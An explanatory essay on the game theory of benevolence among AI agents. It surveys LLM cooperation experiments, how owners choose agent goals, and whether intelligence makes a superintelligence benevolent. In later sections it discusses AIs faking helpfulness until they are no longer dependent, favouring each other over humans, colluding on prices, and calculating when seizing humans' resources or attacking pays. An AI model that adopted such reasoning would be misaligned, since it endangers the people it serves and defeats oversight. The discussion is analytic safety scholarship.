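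Part of this looks like evidential reasoning by selfish agents. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of help from 2 to 5 and then to 10, the required difference fell to 1/5 and 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then helped almost always once the score reached 10–30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which leaves the required difference unchanged, had no such effect. In their written reasoning, the models regularly appealed to their own payoff and rarely to social welfare, and they mentioned superrational arguments more often as the score rose.

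The traces also show the models interpreting the same percentage differently. At 40%, Qwen assumed that the other agent would copy its choice with that probability and otherwise refuse. It calculated 0.8 points for helping and 1 for refusing, so it refused. At 80%, Claude sometimes treated the percentage as the chance that both agents would make the same choice, and calculated 1.6 points for helping and 1.4 for refusing. Helping earns more points than refusing above 50% under Qwen's interpretation, but only above 75% under Claude's. At 100%, Claude instead reasoned that both agents would see that refusing was always better, and refused. It accepted that its copy would make the same choice, but decided before taking this into account.

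Adding a third player reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. For a public goods game with n players and a multiplier of m, Kundu and colleagues calculate that contributing is rational when the similarity score exceeds (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the same value as the weight w required for that game in the earlier table. With three players and m = 1.5, the threshold is 1/2, as in the two-player game. Yet only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity, both partners follow an agent's choice only a quarter of the time, but this is not a good reason to hold back, because payoffs in this game depend on the expected number of contributors, not on everyone contributing at once.

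None of these scores measured anything, so the experiment shows only how models respond to being told that they are alike. Kundu and colleagues next attributed the scores to particular tests, from moral dilemmas to a survey of everyday interests, but this made little difference. Two of the supposed tests were coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to the agents. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still helped about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

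The wording also affected whether the models helped. When the prompt described the agents as 30% different instead of 70% similar, Gemma helped only if the difference was zero, and Claude always refused. In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had helped even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores for the five models and had them play each other. One method usually counted how often two models gave the same answers on a test. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. Average payoffs, where 1 is mutual refusal and 2 is mutual help, were:

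| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows most clearly that the score in the prompt drove cooperation. The same models almost always refused to help each other under one score and mostly cooperated under the other, although they were exactly as similar in both cases. The score was also a poor guide to a partner's behaviour, because GPT-5.4 mini refused at every score. A model that relied on a high score when paired with GPT-5.4 mini would have helped and got nothing in return.

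These experiments mostly used small, inexpensive models at low reasoning effort. Gemini switched much more sharply near the theoretical threshold when it reasoned for longer. Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Stronger models may therefore respond more consistently to similarity, though their responses may also depend on where the similarity score came from.

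Two other studies suggest that models can respond to more than a label. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models helped a stranger whose choices matched their own as much as they helped another instance of the same model, so their help depended on the expected match rather than loyalty to their own kind. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents infer from behaviour whether their partners were similar. The agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents uncertain about their own decision procedure treat their own deliberation as evidence of what a similar partner will do.

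An agent can avoid relying on meaningless similarity scores by inferring similarity from its partner's behaviour. But a partner that knows what behaviour the agent is looking for could imitate that behaviour until refusing to cooperate becomes worthwhile.

Linked decisions can also help rivals at their customers' expense. In another of Kundu and colleagues' games, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets its price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. If both charge 5, a seller that cuts its price to 4 expects 6 − 2s, where s is the probability that its rival makes the same cut. It does better to stay at 5 if s is above 1/2. If the business agent and its competitor both use the same model to set their bids, they could likewise keep prices high without exchanging a message.

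## Whether it pays an owner to build a benevolent agent

An owner who cares only about money may earn more with an agent that gives some weight to other agents' payoffs than with one that cares only about the owner's money. The agent will sometimes give up something the owner would rather have kept. But others may act differently toward an agent once they know what it wants, and the owner may gain more from this than it loses through the agent's generosity. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents".

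Firms do something like this with their managers. *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) describes the textbook case, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If an owner pays a manager partly for sales, the manager will produce more than one paid only for profit would. A rival that expects this produces less, and the owner's profit rises.

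The owner of an artificial agent may be able to set the weight w directly, and will choose a value only for its effect on the owner's payoff.

### Goals that others can see

In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994), Bester and Güth asked whether evolution favours altruistic or selfish preferences. In their model, individuals with different preferences interact rationally, and the preferences that earn more become more common. The same mathematics applies to owners who give their agents whichever goal earns the owners most.

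Two agents, i and j, each choose an amount of effort, x. The payoff to i's owner is

x_i(k·x_j + m − x_i),

where m is a positive constant and k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, the agents' efforts reinforce each other, as when two firms promote the same technical standard. If k is negative, they displace each other, as when each firm's output lowers the price that both receive. Economists call these cases strategic complements and strategic substitutes.

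The best weight for each owner follows in four steps:

1. Agent i maximises its owner's payoff plus w_i times the other owner's. Its best effort is (m + k(1 + w_i)x_j)/2.
2. Agent j reasons in the same way, so if it can foresee one more unit of effort from i, it changes its own effort by k(1 + w_j)/2.
3. Each unit of j's effort is worth k·x_i to i's owner. The owner would like agent i to allow for j's response, but agent i treats j's effort as fixed. What agent i does count is the effect of its effort on the other owner, w_i·k·x_j. The owner can therefore get the effort it wants by choosing w_i so that w_i·k·x_j = k·x_i × k(1 + w_j)/2.
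4. If both owners do this, the efforts are equal and so are the weights. The equation becomes w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives w = k/(2 − k).

The best weight is 1/3 for k = 1/2 and −1/5 for k = −1/2. Potters and Yang's more general model gives the same formula after a change of notation. Bester and Güth compared only altruism with selfishness, so their analysis doesn't cover the negative weight. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle (2000) and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to explain spite. Bolle's paper is a reply, also titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*

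With m = 6, the owners' payoffs are:

| Efforts | A's weight | B's weight | Owner A gets | Owner B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce (k = 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Reinforce | 1/3 | 0 | 16.07 | 16.74 |
| Reinforce | 1/3 | 1/3 | 16.88 | 16.88 |
| Displace (k = −1/2) | 0 | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Displace | −1/5 | 0 | 5.78 | 5.61 |
| Displace | −1/5 | −1/5 | 5.63 | 5.63 |

When efforts reinforce each other, owner A gains a little by being the first to build a caring agent, because B's agent responds by working harder. Owner B gains more without doing anything. Two fully impartial agents would earn their owners 18 each, the highest equal payoff possible, but this would not last because an owner who switched to a selfish agent would get 18.37 and leave the other with 15.43.

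When one agent's effort displaces the other's, owner A's spiteful agent works harder, which leads owner B's agent to work less. B then does better with a spiteful agent too. The owners therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma in choosing their agents' goals, and both end up with less than two selfish agents would have earned them.

An owner's gain from building a benevolent agent depends on how others respond to it, and others can benefit without responding in a way that helps the owner. Users of a search agent benefit when it searches longer, but, as in joint search, they also search less themselves. The owner might do better with an agent that is visibly unwilling to search, because someone else would then have to. An agent that maintains a shared index could instead lead others to contribute more, if each contribution made further contributions more worthwhile.

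Whether benevolence pays for the business agent's owner depends on how the agent competes. If it sets prices for a product that differs somewhat from its rival's, a higher price from one makes a higher price more profitable for the other, so both owners gain from agents with some concern for the rival's profit, while their customers pay more. A bid for a single contract may be more like a contest, in which each side spends effort to improve its chance of winning. Possajennikov (2010), in *On Delegation in Contests and the Survival of Payoff Maximizing Behavior*, shows that in two-player contests the best goal to give an agent is the owner's payoff. At the equilibrium, a small change in one side's effort doesn't alter the other's best effort, so an owner has nothing to gain from giving the agent a different goal. With more than two contestants, such a change does alter the others' best effort,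 so an owner may gain from a different goal.

### Testing the theory on people

Potters and Yang tested these predictions on 180 people, half playing owners and half agents. Owners set a weight for their agent, everyone in the game saw both weights, and the agents then chose their efforts. The predicted weight was 2/3 when efforts reinforced each other and −0.29 when they displaced each other.

The second prediction fit the results well. The owners' average setting was equivalent to a weight of about −0.28, and their most common choice was the most spiteful setting available. But owners also chose mildly spiteful goals when efforts reinforced each other, with an average setting equivalent to a weight of about −0.16.

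Potters and Yang suggest that this was because the agents were already more cooperative than their goals required. In the reinforcing game, the agents' average effort was 7.3, but their assigned weights implied 6.6. When Potters and Yang recalculated the best weight using the agents' actual behaviour, they got about −0.09. If a language model is generous by default, its owner may gain by making it a little tougher, even where concern is best in theory.

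People's motives can also change when they delegate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent. It also cites work in which delegating made people act more selfishly and even cheat.

### Goals that nobody can see

A hidden goal cannot change what others do. Suppose efforts reinforce each other, and B's agent expects A's agent to be selfish and so chooses an effort of 4. If A's owner has secretly given its agent a weight of 1/3, the owner gets 15.89, compared with 16 if the agent were selfish. If B's agent expects a weight of 1/3 but A's agent is secretly selfish, A's owner gets 17.02, compared with 16.88 if the agent had that weight. So an owner has a reason to claim that its agent is benevolent when it is selfish, and others have a reason to ignore the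 claim.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the evolutionary version of this problem in 2007. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) reports their finding that a stable population plays a Nash equilibrium of the game in payoffs if individuals meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences. Its members then behave as selfish agents could, whatever their preferences.

Partial visibility gives an intermediate answer. Suppose the other agent learns the goal with probability r, and the first agent doesn't know whether the other has learned it. The same four steps then give a best weight of rk/(2 − rk). For k = 1/2, the weight falls from 1/3 at r = 1 to 1/7 at r = 1/2, and to zero when the other agent never learns the goal.

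There is some evidence of this in executive pay. Potters and Yang cite a study by Bloomfield, who found that in industries where firms compete on quantity, revenue-based executive pay became more common as concentration increased. This happened only after the law required companies to disclose executive pay arrangements.

Artificial agents could in principle be far more transparent than executives. But an owner can change an agent's prompt in seconds, so disclosure helps only if others can verify it, as with constrained maximisers.

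### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull found that some concern can survive even when goals are hidden, provided that individuals tend to meet others of their own type. They did not start from altruism. They allowed almost any preferences, and the ones that proved stable belong to a type they call *homo moralis*, which maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if the other acted as it does.

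The number κ is the degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at κ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. In the helping game, the agent helps if κ × b > c, the same condition as for the weight w.

They prove that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity, σ, which is a rare type's chance of meeting its own kind. Suppose a few helpers enter a population of refusers and meet each other half the time. With c = 1 and b = 3, a helper averages 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, while refusers, who nearly always meet refusers, get about 0, so helpers spread. A few refusers among helpers would also meet each other half the time. They would average 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, less than the 2 that helpers get from each other, so they would die out. In general, helpers do better than refusers if σ × b >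 c, which is exactly when an agent with κ = σ helps.

Moral agents and altruists don't always act alike. In one Stag Hunt, hunting together is worth 2 to each agent, foraging is worth 1 and hunting alone is worth 0. If the other agent is certain to forage, no altruist would hunt, because hunting would lower its own payoff without raising the other agent's. *Homo moralis* would hunt alone if κ were above 1/2, because each agent would get 2 if both hunted.

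An owner gains from running a helpful agent only if it meets other helpful agents more often than a selfish agent would, a condition called assortativity. A platform that screens its members can provide this, but a large market share is not enough by itself. If 60% of agents run one helpful model and agents meet at random, helpful and selfish agents both meet helpful ones 60% of the time, and the selfish agents receive help without giving any.

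### The rotten kid theorem

The economist Gary Becker gave a more optimistic argument in the 1970s. Friedman's *The Economics of Altruism* explains that Becker brought altruism into economics with one simple assumption, which leads to an evolutionary explanation of altruism even between non-relatives. The explanation requires that those who benefit from the altruist have a reason to treat the altruist well.

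Suppose A has 10 units, B has 2, and A always shares so that they end up equal. Each gets 6. Now suppose that, before A shares, B can give up 1 unit so that A gains 3. B will do this even if it is entirely selfish, because the total rises from 12 to 14 and A's sharing leaves each with 7. B also won't destroy 3 of A's units to gain 1 for itself, because each would then end up with 5. Becker called this the rotten kid theorem, since even a selfish child will act in the family's interest if a generous parent controls the money.

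The theorem holds only if A acts last, has enough to keep giving, and can make up any difference with money. In 1988, Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark challenged the idea that altruism generally makes families work better, partly because a recipient who expects to be rescued may spend too much early on. An agent could likewise waste its own computing time if it knew a benevolent partner would lend it more.

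Another problem is that altruists make weak threats. Suppose two agents can exchange a small favour (cost 1, benefit 4) and a large one (cost 4, benefit 5) in every round, with a discount factor of 0.6. They punish any refusal by permanently reverting to what they would do in a one-off meeting. If both are selfish, an agent that refuses both favours saves 5 now but loses future exchanges worth 4 a round, or 6 in total after discounting, so both favours continue and each agent gets 4 a round.

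If both agents have a weight of 0.3, they will always do the small favour, because 0.3 × 4 is more than 1, so neither can credibly threaten to stop. An agent that refuses the large favour gains 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 in utility and loses only the future exchange of large favours, which is worth 1.95 to it. Each agent therefore refuses, so caring about each other lowers both agents' payoffs to 3 a round.

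This example depends on repetition. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) finds that in single games, increasing altruism can lower the total payoff, but only at unstable equilibria, which a small disturbance would upset. An owner who expects long relationships may therefore want an agent that cares about its partners but is still willing to withdraw its help.

### Prosocial learners

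Another agent may learn to respond to benevolence from what happens, without knowing anything about goals. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) examines whether an owner who controls only one of two learning agents gains by making it prosocial, which in the experiments meant setting w = 1.

In the Stag Hunt described above, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that the other will hunt is at least 1/2. An agent with weight w has this threshold divided by 1 + w, so an impartial agent needs a probability of only 1/4. It hunts more readily, its partner learns that hunting is safe, and both end up with 2 instead of 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that prosociality in either agent makes the good outcome easier to reach. In their simulations of this simple game, making one agent prosocial helped almost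 as much as making both prosocial.

They also trained neural networks on more complicated games. In one, a plant gave 1 point to an agent that picked it young, but 2 points to each agent if either picked it after it matured. Making one agent prosocial improved results, because its partner could easily learn to wait too. It made little difference in a game where a stag chased the nearest agent, because the two agents rarely caught the stag together by chance and so never learned that they could.

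Results were less promising in larger groups. In a star-shaped network of five agents, making the central agent prosocial helped a lot, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five were connected to one another. In a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, even five prosocial agents coordinated badly.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that an owner is better off with a selfish agent if the partner can't adapt. A prosocial agent benefits its owner in games where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to find it.

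### Designing the preferences of language models

These older experiments built the weight into a reward. With a language model, an owner can try describing the goal in a prompt or training the model on examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tried both with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

The experiment used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Without special training, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after its partner had cooperated, compared with 31% for people, and it hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. When prompted to be selfish, or to balance self-interest with morality, it still cooperated often and in ways that didn't follow the incentives.

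Lu and colleagues then trained two versions on 400 worked examples each, one using the choices of a selfish agent and the other using those of *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. After a partner cooperated, the selfish version never cooperated and the moral version did so 89% of the time. When cooperating was much less attractive, the moral version's rate dropped to 32%. But when the selfish version moved first, it always cooperated, even where its own stated beliefs made this a bad choice.

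The researchers also had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, every pair charged more than the competitive price, with untrained GPT-4o charging the most and the moral version the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47.

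Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral preferences may make agents more competitive. But the preferences they trained for imply higher prices. If both firms charged the same price, their profits would be highest at 1.93, so in a single round *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5 should raise its price to about 1.71. The moral version may have learned a general idea of decency that includes customers, or just a habit of charging less. In either case, an owner who specified the formula would not have got the pricing it implies. The experiment also had only three runs per condition.

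A goal can lead to bad results even when the agent follows it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes groups of language-model agents that share a stock of fish. Their prompts gave them either altruistic beliefs, such as the need to preserve the lake for future generations, or selfish ones. With smaller models, selfish groups often survived longer because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

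Rewarding an agent only for its own results has problems too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in social dilemmas. Training them with Advantage Alignment instead led them to cooperate with cooperators, punish defectors, and resist even agents trained to exploit them. An owner seems better off with this kind of agent than with an unconditionally altruistic or purely selfish one, at least where agents meet repeatedly.

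*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the objectives used to train general-purpose assistants don't suit an agent negotiating for its owner against someone with different interests. It proposes extra training in reasoning about the other side's preferences and incentives, and tests this on a small model with 4 billion parameters.

### What developers tell their models about other agents

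Owners usually start from a model whose developer has already shaped its conduct, partly through written principles. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates farming agents that each follow a short constitution, a ranked list of principles in ordinary language. The simplest constitution is altruistic. Others restrict whom an agent may trade with, for example to agents that share with humans, or to agents that are equally restrictive about their own partners. These rules work only if agents can read or infer each other's constitutions.

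Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes the parties Claude acts for from everyone else it deals with, including other AI agents. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests. It should be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, but it need not follow their instructions and may be suspicious of agents that act with ill intent. It should refuse to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in undermining human oversight.

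The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec deal with other agents mainly by setting out whose instructions the model should follow. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default. If another agent's request reaches the model in one of these forms, the model should treat it as information, not as an order.

Neither document assigns a weight to another agent's payoff. Anthropic's wording suggests some concern for the other side's wellbeing, but not enough to concede the owner's interests. Because both texts are public, a rival can get some idea of how an agent built on these models will behave. But the rival usually can't see the owner's prompt, where the owner may have instructed the same model to bargain much harder.

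## Whether greater power or intelligence makes benevolence rational

A selfish agent's reasons to help have so far depended on what other agents might do. They might return the favour, pay for it, make the same choice or treat a known helper better. If B can neither repay nor punish A, nobody else will respond, and the two agents' decisions are unconnected, then none of these reasons applies and a selfish A should refuse to help.

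Some writers expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to help anyway. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall argues that people have become better because they have become smarter. Hall expects machines to become more moral than people because they would be free of humanity's animal heritage. Fox and Shulman (2010) disagree in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*.

### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

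Fox and Shulman consider three ways in which intelligence might make an agent more benevolent. The agent might see that helping serves its other goals, it might acquire a lasting disposition to help, or it might come to value others' welfare for its own sake. They argue that each route is insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent machine unless someone designs it to be benevolent.

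Helping serves an agent's other goals when others can monitor, reward and punish it. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox argued that people may be unable to do any of this to a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than any human. Fox's example was working horses, which people fed and stabled in huge numbers until cars and tractors could do the work, and then kept far fewer. Greater intelligence makes an agent better at predicting whether helping will bring it anything in return.

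An agent that developed a lasting disposition to help others while it needed partners might keep it after it no longer needed them. But the disposition that benefits an agent among equals is usually conditional. Gauthier's constrained maximisers, for example, help only those they expect to help them in return. Such a disposition gives no protection to an agent with nothing to offer. A machine might also fake a helpful disposition until it no longer needed to.

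Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe how a more durable change might come about. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities or better, might rewrite its own utility function to become a better partner, provided others could partly observe the result. A genuine change could last, because the agent would judge any proposal to reverse it by its new goals. But the agent would have to make the change while other agents' reactions still mattered. The change might also make the agent less benevolent, since Miller and colleagues list making threats and blackmail among the abilities such an agent might want to improve.

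Whether intelligence leads an agent to value others' welfare depends on what intelligence is. Fox and Shulman use the example of AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that learns how its environment works and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Better learning improves its choices, but it has no procedure for revising what counts as reward. The example shows that extreme competence and indifference to others are compatible in principle. It leaves open what trained systems will be like, because AIXI needs too much computation to run on any real computer. In *Benevolence*, JoshuaFox concludes that an AGI will be good for humanity only if it values human welfare as an end in itself.

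### When the weaker side has little to offer

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs will have reason to reciprocate with people only while people can benefit them. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, which have little to give in return. AIs might likewise do favours for each other and leave people out. In the repeated game, a strong agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that gives up 1 unit of payoff per round to help a weaker agent should continue only if the help it gets back is worth at least 1.11 units per round.

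A weaker agent can be useful to a stronger one even if it is worse at everything. For example, a lawyer who types faster than any typist may still hire one to free up time for legal work. But weaker agents also use land and energy. If people's work is worth 2 a day to a strong agent and the resources that support them would be worth 5, the agent gains 3 a day by taking the resources and giving up the work.

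Hendrycks also considers kin selection, the evolution of help between relatives. Biologists' condition for it is relatedness × b > c, which has the same form as the rule for the weight w. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards.) People and AIs are not related, so kin selection would at most lead AIs to favour each other.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of unequal relationships. Feudal lords and powerful governments have often taken from their subjects, but economists have identified conditions under which the strong are more likely to serve the weak. One is competition among the strong, since each AI has a reason to offer better terms if people can take their work to a rival.

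A strong agent can also have reason to be benevolent when it has a lasting stake in the weaker side's output. Suppose people produce 10 units per round and the agent takes 4 of them. It could instead seize everything they own, worth 50 units, and end production. At a discount factor of 0.9, the regular income is worth 40, so the agent seizes everything. At 0.95, the income is worth 80, so it lets production continue. If its share is large enough, it will even help people produce more. An agent that takes 40% of output gets back 1.2 when it spends 1 to raise output by 3. In general, help that costs c and raises output by b is rational when the agent's share × b > c, with the share taking the place of w.

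Weaker agents can also trade on credit, producing goods only after the strong agent has paid. The strong agent then has no goods to seize before it pays, and if it destroys the weaker agents after paying, it loses the goods they owe.

All three conditions require people to produce something that a strong agent wants. The paper's bleakest scenario is a powerful superintelligence with no long-term stake in humanity's future. But even an agent with a long-term stake may have no stake in anyone's welfare. A farmer with a lasting stake in a herd, for example, will feed it well and still send it to slaughter. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes humans' treatment of animals as a model for what superintelligent AI might do, which includes companionship and care as well as experimentation and consumption.

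Hendrycks also expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour selfish AIs. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. *The Selfish Machine*, a post about a paper by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies that whether an AI is selfish depends mainly on whether it evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Developers choose which systems to keep and copy, and can select for helpfulness, much as dog breeders select for tameness. This weakens Hendrycks's argument only as long as buyers prefer helpful systems to merely profitable ones.

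### The case for universal benevolence

Mark Waser argued the opposite in *Rational Universal Benevolence*, a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). Waser proposed giving machines a top-level goal of living cooperatively. A machine with this goal would extend moral consideration to anything that has goals and can learn to pursue them better. It could protect itself and punish cheats, but it could not force others into lives they rejected, except to stop selfish acts that harmed the community or to protect those not yet rational.

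The cooperative goal would limit the agent's behaviour but leave it free to pursue other goals within that limit. Waser thought this safer than building a machine to maximise human welfare, because such a machine might misunderstand what people want and impose its mistake on them. For instance, it might keep everyone's body safe while endlessly stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains.

Waser's reasons for adopting the goal are mostly selfish. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* recommends being ethical in order to "obtain assistance, prevent interference" and achieve one's goals. Neither reason applies if the other agents can't assist or interfere. Waser thinks conflict is wasteful even between parties as unequal as humans and rainforests. The example works against the argument, since people have cleared vast areas of rainforest and often made money from it, even though the loss to the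 world was large.

Waser also objects that Fox and Shulman overemphasize power, because people have paid less attention to differences in power as they have become more moral. Lincoln Cannon makes a similar point in reply to the example of horses, citing the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Such concern for beings who cannot repay it shows that a strong agent can have a positive w, but it doesn't show that intelligence alone produces one, because people had sympathy for each other before they extended it to animals.

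Cannon adds that ruthless pursuit of a simple goal could defeat itself. A machine whose goal is to win at chess or make money might destroy the conditions that make chess or money possible. It therefore has a reason to preserve whatever its goal requires. Making money requires somebody to trade with, but a chess machine could build its own opponents, and a machine that makes paperclips needs no other agents.

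Cannon also doubts that an inflexible superintelligence could survive the evolutionary pressures that have made people more benevolent. Those pressures came from living among others of similar strength, and a dominant machine would have no such peers.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Waser accepts that a fixed final goal, such as maximising paperclips, would prevent the normal drift toward morality, and recommends building machines that choose to cooperate. Cannon accepts that developers should engineer benevolence rather than wait for it to emerge. The remaining dispute is whether a highly intelligent agent would keep a fixed goal.

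### Whether intelligence changes final goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely.

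Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. He then argues that if people can build machines with human-level intelligence, they can give those machines a very wide range of goals. From this he concludes that the same is true of any superintelligence people could build, directly or through other machines.

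Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word "intelligence" has two senses in warnings about superintelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find means to a given goal. General intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. They illustrate the first with a foot soldier who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and the second with a general who may decide to give up one battle to win the war. They accept that an agent with instrumental intelligence could have any goal, but doubt that this is true of an agent with general intelligence.

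Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In the usual warnings about AI, such a system can work out that it would win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. But it apparently cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because people sometimes revise their goals after moral reflection, and a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

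*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) replies that the machine could have all these thoughts and still keep its goal. It may know what morality requires and be able to change, but in most situations changing would not serve its current goal. A footballer who wants the team to win has a reason to keep that desire, because without it he might join the other side. Similarly, a selfish agent considering a weight of 1/2 could foresee that, with that weight, it would repeatedly give up 1 so that others gain 3. Each of those acts is a loss of 1 by its present utility, so it would keep its goal. For the same kind of reason, an impartial agent would refuse to become selfish.

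Dung's reply works for agents that judge every change by a single, settled goal. Miller and colleagues' argument is an exception, but it follows the same logic, because the change serves the agent's present goal by winning other agents' cooperation. Agents with competing desires, like people, may be less stable. Lincoln Cannon points out that existing programs also adjust their behaviour when goals compete. An agent with competing desires could reason its way toward benevolence, but the outcome would probably depend on the desires it started with.

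An AI that discovered moral truths through reflection might still not help people. Hendrycks argues that anyone who expects intelligence to make AIs safe must believe that reason can discover moral truths, that acting on those truths would be good for humans, and that AIs which knew them would act on them. Any of these beliefs could be false. A machine that concluded it should maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that use less space and energy. One that followed Kant might refuse to lie to people or kill them, yet do nothing for their welfare. Müller and Cannon say that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not endorse that conclusion.

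Intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at cooperating either. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that developers usually train an agent as if the world were fixed. Once the agent is in use, other agents adapt to it, and what it learned in training becomes less reliable. They recommend testing agents against others that adapt.

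### Limited and unlimited wants

Even a completely selfish agent may leave weaker agents alone if it already has enough. Suppose A holds 60% of some resource and is sure to keep that share as long as it leaves the other 40% to B. A could instead try to take everything, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing.

If A's utility is proportional to its resources, trying to take B's share has an expected utility of 0.8 and keeping its own share has a utility of 0.6, so A tries. If half the resource is enough to satisfy A fully, keeping its share has a utility of 1 and trying still has an expected utility of 0.8, so A leaves B alone.

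Diminishing returns may not be enough. If A's utility is the square root of its share, keeping 60% is worth 0.77, so A still tries. Its wants have to level off more sharply than that, and at an amount it already has or can easily get.

Greater power makes A more likely to win. At a 99% chance of success, an agent with unlimited wants has even more reason to attack, but the satisfied agent still prefers a certain 1 to an expected 0.99. But this assumes A's share is safe. If there is a 5% chance that B will later take everything A has, keeping the peace is worth only 0.95 to A, so attacking, worth 0.99, would be better if victory removed the danger. An agent with limited wants may therefore attack to protect what it has, even if it would not attack to gain more.

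Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks depends on how its expected utility from cooperating compares with its utility from successful and failed aggression. An AI that might lose has less reason to fight than one that is sure to win, and damage from fighting reduces what the winner gains. The following table gives the smallest safe share at which A has no reason to attack, if the winner takes whatever the conflict leaves and the loser gets nothing. The last row assumes that A's utility rises steadily until A has half the resource, then stays constant.

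| A's wants | Share of resource that conflict destroys | 80% chance of winning | 95% chance | Certain to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Satisfied by half | Up to 50% | 40% | 48% | 50% |

If A has unlimited wants and a 60% share, it has no reason to attack when conflict would destroy at least a quarter of the resource. If A were certain to win, conflict would have to destroy at least 40%. The prospect of damage is therefore a weak protection against a much stronger agent, which wins more often and can probably win with less damage.

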